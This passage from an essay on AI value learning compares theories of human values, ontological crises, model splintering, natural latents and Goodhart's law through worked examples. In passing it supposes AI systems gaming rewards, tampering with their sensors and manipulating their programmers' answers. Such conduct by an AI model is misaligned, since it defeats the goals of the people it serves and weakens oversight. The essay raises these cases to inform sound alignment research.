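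The last step is an example of "explaining away", in which finding one cause for something makes other causes less likely. The woman could apply this reasoning to her pleasure in crisps. Suppose the pleasure could come from an innate taste for salt and fat or from a real value that she places on crisps. Either is enough to produce it, and she initially treats the two as independent, each with a probability of 50 per cent. The pleasure raises her probability that she values crisps to 67 per cent. When she becomes certain that she has the innate taste, that probability falls back to 50 per cent. Her pleasure is then no longer evidence about whether she values crisps, so her wish to eat better may decide the question.

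A commenter objected that this depends on where she draws the line, since she could count the innate taste as interference with her values or as one of them. Two people with the same reward signals could draw the line differently, and no further evidence would show which was right. Wentworth accepted that evidence might not settle it, but said the same is true of many useful latent variables. For example, in a simple statistical model of a gas, someone who knew the speed of every molecule would still be slightly uncertain about the temperature.

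The comparison with a gas shows that a little uncertainty is harmless, but that uncertainty shrinks as the number of molecules grows, and nobody has shown that a disagreement about crisps would shrink in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell don't claim that people have real values to discover, only that people reason as if they did. Another commenter thought that people's values simply change, as grapes turn into wine. Each description fits some cases. The woman might say "I thought I wanted crisps, but I was just bored", or "I used to love crisps, but I've gone off them".

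### Her brain's evaluative signals

Gordon Worley, in *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, looks for values below the level of thoughts. Valence is the positive or negative quality of a feeling, so pleasure has positive valence and fear has negative valence. In Worley's model, many control systems in the brain each respond to the perceived state of the world with a number, and the brain combines these numbers into one. If $v_1,\dots,v_k$ are the systems' responses and $A$ is the rule for combining them, a person prefers state $x$ to state $y$ when

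$$A\big(v_1(x),\dots,v_k(x)\big) > A\big(v_1(y),\dots,v_k(y)\big).$$

Worley's case for this is partly practical. Scientists could in theory measure valence, so finding out what the woman values would become a problem in neuroscience instead of philosophy. He also cites the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who argues that valence lets people compare options that otherwise have nothing in common. Carruthers notes that a common painkiller can dull grief and pleasure as well as physical pain, which suggests a shared mechanism. But Hayden and Niv's article shows that the evidence for a single scale of value in the brain is disputed.

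Carruthers and Worley disagree about how valence relates to value. Carruthers thinks valence represents value, roughly as vision represents colour, so the crisps seem good to the woman but might not be. Worley thinks this explains something simple in terms of something more complicated. He thinks the brain constructs values out of valence, and what people call their values is the experience of adding up the signals. He says his account is still a sketch and depends on future discoveries in neuroscience.

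The result also depends on when the learner measures her values. Suppose that at nine o'clock the taste of crisps contributes 6 points and guilt takes away 2, for a total of 4. An apple gets 3, so she prefers crisps. On Sunday morning, the thought of the taste contributes only 2 points and guilt still takes away 2, so crisps get 0 and she prefers the apple. Worley acknowledges that his model describes values at a single moment, and suggests that lasting values may be something people construct afterwards. But an assistant that orders a week's food on Sunday still has to choose which moment's values to use.

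Steiner accepted that the brain plausibly rates most decisions in a single currency, but he denied that this currency is what people mean by their values. In his view, the brain's signals are inputs to a decision, while preferences are patterns that people find in one another's decisions, at a higher level of description. Worley agreed that neuroscience would not be enough, but thought it would be necessary. The crisps example supports Steiner. A learner could measure every signal in the woman's brain and still not know whether healthy crisps would count as eating better, because "eating better" is one of her concepts and not a quantity of valence.

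Another proposal looks at how the brain predicts reward. Many reinforcement learning programs have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which learns to estimate how much reward will follow. One researcher argues that the brain's dopamine system works like a critic and that human preferences are largely its estimates, even when people value something abstract like freedom. This would be useful for AI safety because designers could give an AI system a similar critic, prompt the system to think about human flourishing, and then raise the value the critic assigned to it. But the best evidence for this view comes from animals making simple predictions, such as a mouse learning that food follows a red light.

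Steiner again disagreed, arguing that heroin would excite his critic enormously, but he doesn't want it. His history has trained the actor to avoid it, so someone who examined only the critic would get his values wrong. The researcher replied that the critic also gives very low scores to the consequences Steiner can foresee, such as withdrawal and a ruined life. This reply works for someone who stops to think about the consequences, but the woman may not do so at nine o'clock, and her critic's estimates at that moment would reflect salt and fat more than her plans.

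Another problem with using the critic is that it gives high scores to anything that predicts reward, which might include the rustle of a crisp packet. An assistant that tried to maximise the critic's estimates could keep rustling packets, at least until the woman's critic learned that the sound no longer predicted reward.

### Concepts with feelings attached

Sotala's own definition of values combines signals with concepts. He suggests that people form concepts by grouping together situations that have led to reward, and that these concepts, which carry positive or negative feelings, are their values. As support, he cites a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. It represented two screens as similar when they were about equally good for its score, even if they looked different.

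Sotala also separates wanting from liking, which depend on different brain processes, so an intervention can reduce one without affecting the other. He tentatively gives more weight to liking, because things that people want without liking seem closer to compulsions. If the woman enjoys the first few crisps and then finishes the packet without noticing, then under his definition she places a small value on crisps, and the rest of her eating is something like a compulsion. If she enjoys every crisp, the value is larger. She finishes the packet in both cases, so the learner would need evidence from her brain or her own report to tell them apart.

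Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, places human values further from the brain's reward signals. He argues that they are mainly linguistic concepts, which people learn from their culture much as a language model learns from text. In his view, innate drives matter most when people are hungry or in danger. In rich countries most people's basic needs are met, so reward gives them little guidance, and they rely instead on ideas about what they should do. The brain then attaches good or bad feelings to those ideas.

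On this view, her wish to eat better is a good example of a human value, while she eats crisps in the evening mostly because of an older system that learns from reward. An assistant would find her values by understanding the language she thinks about food in. Millidge adds that language models already have detailed knowledge of such concepts, so the harder task is to make an AI system act on them.

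Millidge also describes the main weakness, which is that feelings attached to one idea can spread to another if people often encounter the two together. He thinks most propaganda works this way. The woman may have got her idea of eating better from a doctor, or from years of advertisements for diet products. A learner that treats the concept as her value will pick up the advertisers' influence along with the doctor's. Millidge wouldn't expect to find purer values underneath, because he thinks values are as irregular as language, with no neat moral system behind them. He calls his theory speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details. Still, it explains why the woman can describe her wish to eat better in a sentence and argue about what it includes, which Worley's model leaves unclear.

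### What she would say after long reflection

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, proposed a way to define a person's values without finding them anywhere in the person. His proposal is a form of indirect normativity, which means specifying a process that would produce the right values instead of listing them. For the woman, it would work roughly as follows. Scientists record enough about her brain to define precisely how she would respond to anything she saw or heard. The designer then describes an imaginary setting in which she has a comfortable place to think, powerful computers and as much time as she needs. The AI system should maximise whatever utility function she would finally write down there.

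The system would not have to run the whole simulation, which would take far too much computing power. It could reason about the likely answer, just as we can be confident that she would not ask for a world without food. On crisps, she might decide that her health matters more, or equally that she had worried too much and a packet in the evening does no harm.

Under this proposal, more detail helps the learner. A model of every neuron in the woman's brain contains no term for what she wants, but the learner uses it only to predict what she would say, and a more accurate model predicts that better. Steiner agrees that identifying value judgements with the predicted output of a particular physical system avoids some problems of interpretation.

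But a designer has to choose the questions and the conditions. If the simulated woman has no body, she will never feel hungry or tired at nine o'clock, and she may forget how much the crisps meant to her. If she has one, the designer must decide how hungry she is. The designer must also decide whether the simulation begins on Sunday morning or Tuesday night, which books she can read, and whom she can talk to. Steiner points out that a person's judgement on a hard moral question might depend on the order in which they read books. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's argument expected that even after as much reflection as possible, some people would choose artificial bliss and others would refuse it.

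A designer could try to avoid these choices by asking the simulated woman what conditions she would like. She could start with an hour to think, spend it planning a better week, and spend the week planning a better year. This gives her more control, but the designer still chooses the conditions for the first hour. Nobody has run an experiment to find out whether the effects of that first hour on a person would fade or grow over the years.

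Another danger, Steiner warns, is that a system searching for the input with the most positive predicted reaction will tend to find inputs for which the model of the person wrongly predicts a positive reaction. Christiano's fixed starting conditions reduce this risk, because the AI system doesn't choose what the simulated person sees. Even so, a simulated person who thinks for a thousand years is in a situation unlike any a real person has faced, and a model that fits a real brain well might still predict badly there. Christiano offered the idea as a precise example of a goal that might not be terrible to maximise, not as a practical plan for controlling AI.

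### How she wants to be modelled

Steiner proposes that a learner should model people the way they want to be modelled. These wishes are meta-preferences, a term he uses broadly to include people's opinions about which of their preferences are real, how to settle conflicts between them, and how others should interpret their behaviour. If the woman wants the assistant to think of her as someone who cares about her health and has weak moments, then eating the crisps is a lapse and the assistant should stop buying them. If she wants it to treat her as an adult who has earned a treat, it should buy them without comment.

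He explains why people need such opinions using two things he likes, dancing and the taste of sugar. "I like dancing" belongs to a model that divides his day into activities, such as dancing or taking the bus. "I like the taste of sugar" belongs to a model of sensations that last a few seconds. Both models are good, but neither contains the judgement, obvious to him, that he shouldn't give up dancing to stay at home and eat sugar all day. Similarly, the woman's liking for crisps is about the taste of each mouthful, while her wish to eat better is about her diet over months.

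People also reject some models altogether. In the most detailed physical model, one could say that the woman "wants" to obey the laws of physics. She would not accept this as a description of her values, however well the model predicted her behavior. The proposal's greatest strength is that her opinion about how to model her gives a learner a reason to prefer a model in which she has goals, which accuracy does not.

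It can be hard to say what someone's meta-preference is. Steiner, in *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, gives the example of a smoker who wants to quit. This could mean that the smoker would take a pill to remove the desire to smoke, that they have certain feelings and talk in a certain way, or that, if they helped train a powerful AI, they would change its code so that it didn't count smoking as a real preference. The woman might complain about her crisps every day but refuse such a pill and never touch the assistant's settings. Steiner thinks that these actions share a pattern but no essence, so a learner has to infer meta-preferences from evidence, as it does other preferences.

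How a learner would do this depends on its design. A language model could represent meta-preferences as text about text, such as a statement that it is bad to say that robbing a bank is good. Language models state meta-preferences well, but Steiner thinks it is hard for them to use a written description of how someone wants to be modelled to change how they model that person. An agent that plans using a model of the world that includes itself could treat a person's wishes about its reasoning much like that person's other wishes, but it is hard to get such an agent to learn any human preferences reliably.

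The levels could also go on forever. The woman may wish she didn't want crisps, and also wish she worried less about wanting them. One response is to treat each level as producing the level below and look for a set of judgements that approves of itself. Steiner prefers to treat the higher levels as corrections that quickly get smaller. Unlike Christiano's system, one that applied these corrections would not have to simulate years of reflection. Most people, when asked what someone would do if they were a better person, answer from a rough idea of what better people are like, and an AI system could do the same. It might get this wrong, since its concept of a better person could differ from ours.

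### The circularity

To learn how the woman wants to be modelled, the assistant has to interpret what she says and does. For that it needs a model of her, which is what it was trying to choose. *Goodhart*, the last essay in a series by Steiner, acknowledges and accepts that the approach is self-referential.

A simple example shows when the circle does no harm. Suppose that the assistant gives a weight $w$ to the woman's words and $1-w$ to her behaviour. Her words suggest that she wants it to give her words a weight of 0.9. Her behaviour, such as ignoring its reminders about fruit, suggests that she wants a weight of 0.2. If the assistant averages the two suggestions using its current weights, its next weight is

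$$w' = 0.9w + 0.2(1-w) = 0.2 + 0.7w.$$

If the assistant starts by trusting only her words, $w$ goes from 1 to 0.9, then 0.83, then 0.78. If it starts by trusting only her behaviour, $w$ goes from 0 to 0.2, then 0.34, then 0.44. The assistant needs a model to start with, but $w$ ends at about 0.67 from either one.

Suppose instead that the assistant follows whichever kind of evidence it currently trusts more, without averaging. If it starts at 0.6, it follows her words, moves to 0.9 and stays there, so it will probably stop buying crisps. If it starts at 0.4, it follows her behaviour, moves to 0.2 and stays there, so it will probably keep buying them. In either case, it can correctly report that, according to its own model of her, it models her in the way she wants. It is unknown which kind of process real meta-preferences would produce.

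Steiner accepts the circularity because he thinks there is no true model of a person's values to serve as an independent standard. *Goodhart* argues that it is fine to want an AI system to reason about people in a particular way, "with no deep justification needed". Some dependence on the starting point is also unavoidable. A learner has to start with the idea that it should learn the values of humans rather than, say, the "values" of the evolution that shaped them. It can't get that idea by learning about human meta-preferences, because it would first need a reason to consult humans.

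He does worry about where the process might lead, because each change to a person's values affects what they want to change next. He compares this to water flowing downhill. The water may stop in a nearby lake, which stands for someone still recognisably human, with slightly more consistent preferences. Or it may reach the ocean, where many different people would end up alike and nothing of the original person would remain. The woman might want to be more disciplined about food, then want still more discipline once she had it, and could end up taking no pleasure in meals at all. Steiner adds that changes can come in sudden jumps, which makes it harder to use distance from the starting point as a warning.

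Armstrong holds many of the same views, but according to a discussion between Steiner and another researcher, he thinks the process should end in a utility function, because an agent that maximises one has no reason to keep revising its goals. Steiner is more interested in techniques for learning the whole structure of people's models than in reaching a utility function. Armstrong's approach gives a designer a definite end point, but it settles conflicts that the woman herself may never have settled.

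Another critic argued that if there were no fact about what a person wants overall, there would be no fact about whether an AI system was aligned with that person, and so no problem to solve. Steiner answers that a system can still fail by the standards of other reasonable models of the person. An assistant that filled the woman's house with crisps because one model gave crisps a very high score would be wrong according to nearly every other model of her, including the ones she uses when she talks about her life. This answer works best for gross errors and is weaker when two models are about equally reasonable and she has no settled opinion about which to use.

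There is also reason to doubt Steiner's claim that even the instructions for locating human values must be messy. One commenter pointed out that the economic value of a nail is complicated, since it depends on everything people might do with nails, yet markets find it through a mechanism with a clean mathematical description. There may be a similarly clean way to point to a person's values, and a learner that used it would depend much less on its starting model. But a market works because buyers and sellers have already decided what they want at each price, and the woman hasn't yet decided what she wants.

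Steiner lists many problems he hasn't solved, including how to find models of people as agents inside a large model of the world, how to compare preferences from different models, and how to turn a person's opinion about the learner into a change in its parameters. His proposal gives the best account of what a designer should try to do, but it is among the furthest of the five from a working system.

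### What more detail changes in each proposal

The five proposals can now be set against the worry that a finer model changes or loses a person's values.

| Where the learner looks | What the woman values | What a finer model of her changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | Crisps, going by her evenings | Which of her movements count as choices |
| Mental models | Crisps for the taste and better food for her health | How well the learner can tell which mental model she is using |
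| Evaluative signals | Crisps at nine o'clock, perhaps an apple on Sunday | How precisely the learner can measure each signal |
| Long reflection | Whatever she would finally say | How accurately the learner can predict her answer |
| Meta-preferences | Whatever she values in the model she endorses | How well the learner can tell which model that is |

Under all five proposals, the designer decides what kind of thing the learner should look for, and keeps that target even if another would predict behaviour more accurately. The person's values therefore don't disappear when the learner finds a better way to predict her. The learner might still fail to find them, or find the wrong ones, and a more detailed model can still change which values it infers under each proposal. For example, a brain scan might show that she no longer enjoys the crisps, or that she reaches for the packet before she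 has made any decision.

For most purposes, the best target is her own concepts, because they give "eating better" its meaning. Her choices and brain signals are evidence about those concepts and can show that she is fooling herself, but they can't show what would count as success. Her meta-preferences are the most defensible way to settle conflicts between her concepts, since otherwise the designer would settle them without consulting her. When she has no opinion yet, a prediction of what she would say after reflection could help, if she would accept the conditions of that reflection.

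An assistant that only orders groceries can avoid most of this by asking her on Sunday whether she wants crisps that week, and perhaps whether Sunday is a good time to ask. A system that acts for her in situations she has never imagined can't rely on her to answer every question in advance, so it has to extend her concepts itself, starting from a model of her that somebody else chose.

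## Whether the chosen level can stay fixed as the learner improves

A designer who tells a learner to look for a woman's values in her own concepts must also ensure that it keeps doing so as the rest of its knowledge grows. Suppose the learner has inferred that she wants to go to the gym. Three later changes could undermine that conclusion: more data about her, new categories in the learner's model of the world, and a powerful system that acts on the inference.

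### Data, categories and optimisation

Of the ways a learner can improve, getting more data usually causes the least trouble. A learner that watches a woman only in January may decide that she is devoted to the gym, then revise this in March if she has stopped going. If its model is misspecified, the estimate can settle on a wrong answer and shift again when she moves to a town without a gym. But the concepts "want" and "gym" stay in the model throughout, and only the strength of the inferred preference changes.

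New categories can remove the terms in which the learner stated its conclusion. Suppose it concludes that a person wants to go to the gym, then starts describing the world as molecules instead of people and buildings. The conclusion doesn't become false, but the learner can now express it only by translating it into the new terms, and several translations may be possible.

Optimisation can make the learner's estimate unreliable even if the data and categories stay the same. A system that tries to maximise a person's gym visits might cancel everything else in her week. The learner estimated her values from ordinary weeks, when she also worked and slept, so the estimate is a poor guide to what she values in a week without work or sleep.

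A remedy for one of these changes may not help with the others. The learner won't find out how to express "gym" in terms of molecules by watching her for another year, and even a perfect translation won't make it safe to maximise her gym visits.

### Freezing the model of what she wants

The simplest way to deal with new categories is to freeze the model that contains her values while the learner improves its best predictive model separately. A better account of her neurons then can't replace the frozen model.

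Freezing everything would be a mistake, because people change. The learner would keep sending her to the gym after she had taken up swimming. This mistake would be easy to make, since *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) found that 53 per cent of the alignment papers it reviewed treated values as static. A designer could instead freeze only the categories and let the learner keep updating the strength of each preference.

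Steiner objects in *The AI is the model* that the designer would have to freeze more than the concept "want", because "abstraction is contagious". Suppose an AI system's best predictive model describes atoms, and we want it to recognise that Steiner wants to go to the gym. The system then needs "go" and "gym" at the same level of description as "want", as with the woman's strawberry.

Steiner compares the result to an umwelt, a biologist's term for the world as a particular animal perceives it. A tick's umwelt consists largely of things to climb on and mammals, which it recognises by smell and body temperature. A model of what Steiner wants has to include his umwelt, because his plans and desires refer to the things in it. The frozen part therefore grows from a list of preferences into a model of the whole world as he perceives it.

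A system could not convert all this into a utility function once and then discard the model. Steiner points out that the function would have to score whole histories, since people care about things like duration and change. If 20 yes-or-no facts are enough to describe a day, there are about a million possible days and about $10^{42}$ possible weeks. No system could store a separate score for each week, so it would have to use the model of his world every time it made a plan.

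The frozen model must also stay connected to the finer one. A system that plans using only the frozen model gives up the finer model's better predictions, but if it plans using the finer model, it has to work out whether each predicted arrangement of atoms counts as Steiner being at the gym. *Goodhart* lists the choice between these two approaches as an unsolved problem. The connection has to change whenever the finer model does, so freezing her values or his does not remove the translation problem.

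In an online discussion, one participant thought a capable system could handle the translation easily. Even if it modelled the world as quantum fields, it could predict how a person would answer the question "Is this a gym?" and use that answer. Another participant replied that this works while a real person is there to check the result. When no one is there, the system relies on a model of the person's judgement that it learned in other situations, and the model could differ from the person's actual judgement in those cases. This problem is more worrying for plans too complicated for anyone to check than it is for gyms.

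Steiner concludes that designers shouldn't expect to find a separate "human values" object inside an AI system, because every part of the system may affect how it interprets people. This is a good argument against freezing a short list of preferences, but it leaves open whether a designer could freeze a large model of a person's world and keep repairing its connection to the learner's more detailed model.

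### Ontological crises

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) studied how an agent could repair this kind of connection. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new model of the world in which its goal is no longer well defined. In De Blanc's example, an agent that knows classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it no longer has an obvious way to tell which states meet its goal.

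An agent could avoid the crisis by caring only about its own sensor readings, which stay the same when its model changes. But designers usually want an agent to change the world, and an agent that cares only about its readings may tamper with its sensors instead.

De Blanc proposes translating between the models instead. If $U$ scores the states of the old model and $\phi$ turns each state of the new model into probabilities over states of the old one, the agent can score a new state by averaging $U$ over those probabilities. To find $\phi$, a program searches for it together with a translation in the opposite direction. The program adjusts both so that, starting from either model, translating a state, predicting the result of an action and translating back gives nearly the same prediction as not translating.

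He tested this on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four positions. It can move left or right and see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best translation from ten runs of the program was roughly as follows.

| Position in the new model | Position in the old model |
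|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The translation gives the right end of the new corridor a score of 1 and every other position 0, as most people would expect. If the agent's goal had instead been to stand at position 3, the same translation would give the new position 3 a score of about 0.5 and position 4 a score of 1, so the agent would go to position 4. In the original corridor, position 3 was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. Going to position 4 is right if the designer meant the first description, but wrong if the designer meant the second.

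The right end is easy to translate because the agent can detect it in both models. A person's values are more like the middle of the corridor, since no sensor detects them directly. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. He offered it as a starting point for work on the problem, and suggested studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

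### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases where concepts that worked in one model stop working in another. In his formal account, a reward function defined in an old model splinters if there is no natural way to define it in the new model, or if there are several natural ways and they disagree.

His main example comes from Yudkowsky. A robot sorts "rubes", which are red cubes, from "bleggs", which are blue eggs, and earns a point for each rube. Its old model records only colour, so the reward is defined as a point for each red object. Its new model also records shape. In a batch of 100 rubes and any number of bleggs, counting red objects and counting cubes both give 100 points. If 10 red eggs then arrive, counting red objects gives 10 points and counting cubes gives none. The old model doesn't determine which is right.

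New detail does not always have this effect. If the robot learns to tell red from reddish purple, but every object of either colour is still a rube, it can carry on as before. Armstrong also requires the new definition of the reward to be "natural", by which he means simple. Without that requirement, the robot could define a reward that counts every red object except one particular egg, and almost any new model would splinter almost any reward. His account therefore depends on choosing a measure of simplicity, which is difficult.

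A series of small changes can hide an ambiguity in a learner's reward. Suppose the robot leaves its training room while it still records only colour. The natural extension of its reward is to count red objects everywhere. When it later learns about shape, the natural extension is still to count red objects. Neither step reveals the ambiguity, but comparing the final model directly with the training room does, because the room's examples fit a reward for counting cubes just as well. Armstrong therefore recommends checking each new model against the original examples, not only against the previous model. A learner that improves a little every day would need to keep the evidence from which it first inferred a person's values.

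The same idea applies to the woman at the gym. Suppose the learner infers that she values exercise. All the exercise she has ever done took effort and made her fitter. Then someone invents a machine that strengthens her muscles while she sleeps. The machine is ideal for her if "exercise" meant getting fitter, but useless if it meant effort. She may already have an opinion that the learner can ask about. Or she may never have separated the two, in which case she will be partly deciding what she values when she answers. Armstrong distinguishes these cases because more feedback is enough in the first, while the second also requires a way to resolve the ambiguity.

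One critic objected that splintering covers two different problems, changes in a learner's surroundings and changes in its model. A program that learned to tell cats from dogs using only black cats and white dogs will make mistakes when shown a white cat, although its categories have not changed. The critic thought designers would prevent the first problem by monitoring the program's surroundings and the second by limiting changes to its model. Armstrong was more interested in what a learner should do once it notices either problem, and the critic agreed that the options at that point might be much the same.

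Armstrong illustrates his answer with a new version of the blue-minimising robot, which gets a reward for shooting blue cells. The robot notices that the blue cells are mostly cancer cells, that some cancer cells are not blue, and that it gets less reward when it shoots too hard. It concludes that its reward may be a rough approximation to destroying cancer, so it avoids anything that would be bad under either interpretation and asks its programmers which they meant. It repeats this process as it learns more. Eventually it can predict and manipulate their answers, so it learns nothing by asking and has to rely partly on what less biased versions of them would say.

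A commenter doubted that the robot could ask useful questions, because its concepts might be statistical patterns that are hard to present to a programmer, and there is no obvious rule for when to interrupt the programmer. Armstrong accepts that the robot wouldn't do this by default and would have to be designed to. His proposal still improves on freezing, because the learner checks for when a concept stops applying clearly instead of assuming it always will apply.

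### Natural latents

De Blanc and Armstrong consider what to do once the learner has a new model. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask which concepts are certain to carry over to a new model before that model is known. If a person's values were among those concepts, the learner could improve its model without losing the values.

They consider two models that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

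$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

The first condition is mediation. Once we know $\Lambda$, learning about one part gives no further information about the other. The second is redundancy, which means we can work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone.

The standard example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a closed container. Measuring either of two small regions that are not too close together gives a very precise estimate of the temperature (redundancy). Once we know the temperature, knowing the exact motion of the molecules in one region gives us almost no information about their motion in the other (mediation). Temperature is therefore a natural latent, at least approximately.

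Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent is a function of the latent variables in any rival model that makes the same predictions about the two parts and fully explains the connection between them. Both regions of the gas carry information about the temperature, so the temperature is part of what they share. A rival model has to account for everything they share, so its variables must be enough to calculate the temperature.

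They also prove the converse, that no other latent variables have this guarantee. A rival model could use the complete state of the first region as its latent variable, because once that state is known, the second region gives no further information about the first. A variable that is guaranteed to carry over must therefore be a function of the first region alone. By the same argument, it must also be a function of the second region alone, which is what redundancy means.

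This partly answers de Blanc's example. An agent that adopts a quantum model may no longer treat atoms as basic objects, but it can still calculate the temperature if the new model makes the same predictions about the two regions and explains their connection. The agent can be sure of this before it knows any quantum physics.

The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine someone who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether most flips were heads, and then repeats the process. The two records usually match, but they may differ if the coin is nearly fair. If every bias is equally likely at the start, someone who sees one batch of flips is still uncertain about the other batch's record by 0.058 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem implies that someone who knows the coin's bias is uncertain about the record by at most about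 0.12 bits.

### Whether values are natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires the two models to make the same predictions, but a more detailed model of a person is attractive because it predicts better. In the earlier example, the model of a woman's goals predicted 90 per cent of her choices correctly and the mechanism model predicted 99 per cent, so the theorem does not apply to those choices.

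A designer could look for other observations on which the models agree. In the discussion of *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, one of its authors confirms that two models need to agree only about the chosen parts of the world. The two models of the woman might disagree about whether she will go to the gym this Tuesday but agree about how often she will go in a typical month. The guarantee would then cover only what can be inferred from her monthly totals. It would not help in new situations where the models' predictions differ, such as the injection of heroin.

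*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies transducers that agree only approximately. A transducer is a model with hidden states that takes in actions and produces observations. One transducer might produce 0, 1, 0, 1 with two states, and another might produce the same sequence with four. Merging the four states in pairs turns the larger transducer into the smaller one, so the two share the same underlying structure.

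Cifuentes asks whether such a match still exists when the predictions differ slightly. For unrestricted transducers, it may not, as simple counterexamples show. For linear transducers, which represent their states as points in a space and update them with linear operations, an approximate match does exist if the system needs only a finite number of dimensions. The smallest linear models of sufficiently similar behaviour then all match a common model, with an error proportional to the difference in their predictions. Cifuentes proves something similar for transducers whose current state, action and observation determine the next state.

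This makes exact agreement less important, but only if the models are of the right kind, are in their smallest form and make nearly the same predictions. A difference between 90 and 99 per cent may be too large, and a detailed brain model is unlikely to be the smallest model that predicts her gym visits. Another theorem, in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026), shows when two models will recover the same variables for a particular task. It also assumes that the models account for the observations equally well.

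Even if the predictions agree, it may not be possible to work out a person's values from separate parts of her behaviour. It is most plausible for things she does often. If the woman who likes strawberries chooses a snack every afternoon for 2,000 days, we can tell from either half of the record whether she usually takes the strawberry, much as with the coin. If nothing else connects the two halves, the frequency of her choices is approximately a natural latent.

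But a strong preference, a weaker one, or mere habit could all lead her to take strawberries equally often, so the frequency alone doesn't show how much she values them. The theorem guarantees only that every model that predicts her snacks well will contain this frequency in some form. It doesn't establish which interpretation of the frequency is correct when they all give the same predictions.

The woman who eats crisps and says she wants to eat better is a harder case. Her wish is a natural latent between what she says and what she eats only if a learner can infer it from either one alone. Suppose the learner starts out undecided about whether she has the wish, and her eating leaves it only 70 per cent confident. It then still has 0.88 of its original 1 bit of uncertainty. The theorem's limit is twice this error, or 1.76 bits, which is uninformative because uncertainty about a yes-or-no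 question can never exceed 1 bit.

Mediation is also doubtful, because what a woman says in the morning and what she eats at night may be connected by her tiredness, mood and finances as well as her values. A latent variable that accounted for the whole connection would have to include all of these. It might carry over perfectly to a finer model and still not be what anyone would call her values.

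Natural latents may be more useful for representing the things people want than for representing the wanting itself. A learner could infer that a building is a gym from the equipment inside or from how its members talk about it. If "gym" is roughly a natural latent, a finer model should contain enough information to find gyms. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* proposes using natural latents this way, which would help with the part of the frozen model that Steiner expects to spread.

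This account is still incomplete. According to the essay, everyday concepts probably need more complicated structures built from several natural latents. A natural latent does not always exist, and a reader of an earlier essay, also called *Natural Latents*, considers it an open question which environments and agents produce many of them.

### Concepts as well-organised notebooks

*Condensation* explains Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which allows for many shared concepts instead of one. An information desk where visitors may ask several questions at once illustrates the theory. Each notebook at the desk is labelled with the questions it helps to answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant label. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that clerks carry as few pages as possible.

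Suppose the answer to a question about flowing water takes 100 pages, the answer to a question about animal populations takes another 100, and both include the same 30 pages on differential equations. With two separate notebooks, a visitor who asks both questions needs 200 pages. Moving the shared pages into a third notebook reduces this to 170, and a visitor with one question still needs only 100. Eisenstat proves that two people who organise the same information nearly as well as possible will end up with roughly equivalent concepts.

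*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result. The more general theory suits people better, since how much a woman values her health might affect what she says, eats and does at weekends, while her taste for salt affects only what she eats. But condensation works well when a few observations are enough to estimate each concept precisely. The points in one cluster on a graph can be enough to estimate its centre precisely, but seeing a woman eat crisps one evening gives little evidence of how much she values her health.

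The result also depends on which questions the learner has to answer. A learner asked about nerve signals may organise its notebooks differently from one asked what would satisfy her. To make both learners' concepts match, the designer therefore has to choose the questions.

### Goodhart's law without true values

Even a learner whose categories never change can go wrong when a system acts on what it has inferred. Neth analyses an example in which someone cares equally about happiness and beauty but can measure only happiness. If $x$ is the amount of happiness and $y$ the amount of beauty, the options are limited by

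$$2^x+2^y\le 20,\qquad x\ge 0,\quad y\ge 0.$$

The person starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6. A system that maximises only happiness raises it to about 4.25 units but leaves no beauty, so the total falls to about 4.25. If the person instead starts with 2 units of each, the same optimisation raises the total from 4 to about 4.25. Leaving out something a person values is therefore dangerous, but whether it does harm depends on where they start and how much they have to lose.

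Neth's example assumes there is a true total to lose. Steiner doubts that people have a single set of true values, so he restates Goodhart's law without them. The usual version, which he calls Absolute Goodhart, says that optimising a proxy drives it away from what a person truly values. In his version, Relative Goodhart, optimising one model of a person's values drives it away from other reasonable models of the same person, especially those people find obvious when they talk about what they want.

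In his example, a system chooses a meal using ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine of them rate a certain meal 2 out of 10, and the last rates it 1,000 out of 10. Suppose all ten rate an ordinary dinner 8. The first meal's average is 101.8, so a system that averages the ratings will choose it. A system that uses the median or the lowest rating will choose the ordinary dinner.

Steiner thinks averaging is wrong here because the ten models are different ways of describing a person, none of which is the true one. Averaging would be reasonable if one of them were true and the system didn't know which, since a one-in-ten chance of a meal that good might be worth taking. Steiner doesn't want one way of modelling him to produce an enormous score while the other reasonable ways produce confusion or dislike. This is a meta-preference, so a system could learn it from people like any other.

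The designer still has to decide how cautious to be. One option is to subtract a penalty for disagreement from each meal's average rating, such as a multiple of the standard deviation. For the strange meal the standard deviation is about 299, so the ordinary dinner wins only if the multiple is more than about 0.31. The result also depends on which models are included. If the designer keeps averaging but adds more models that rate the strange meal 2 and the ordinary dinner 8, the ordinary dinner wins once there are about 167 models in total. Using the lowest rating avoids this dependence on the number of models, but then a single badly designed model can rule out any option by rating it low.

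Powerful optimisation makes such meals more likely to come up, because models that fit the same data tend to give similar answers near that data and very different ones far from it. An ordinary cook would probably never think of such a meal, but a system searching for the highest score might well find it.

### Staying where the models agree

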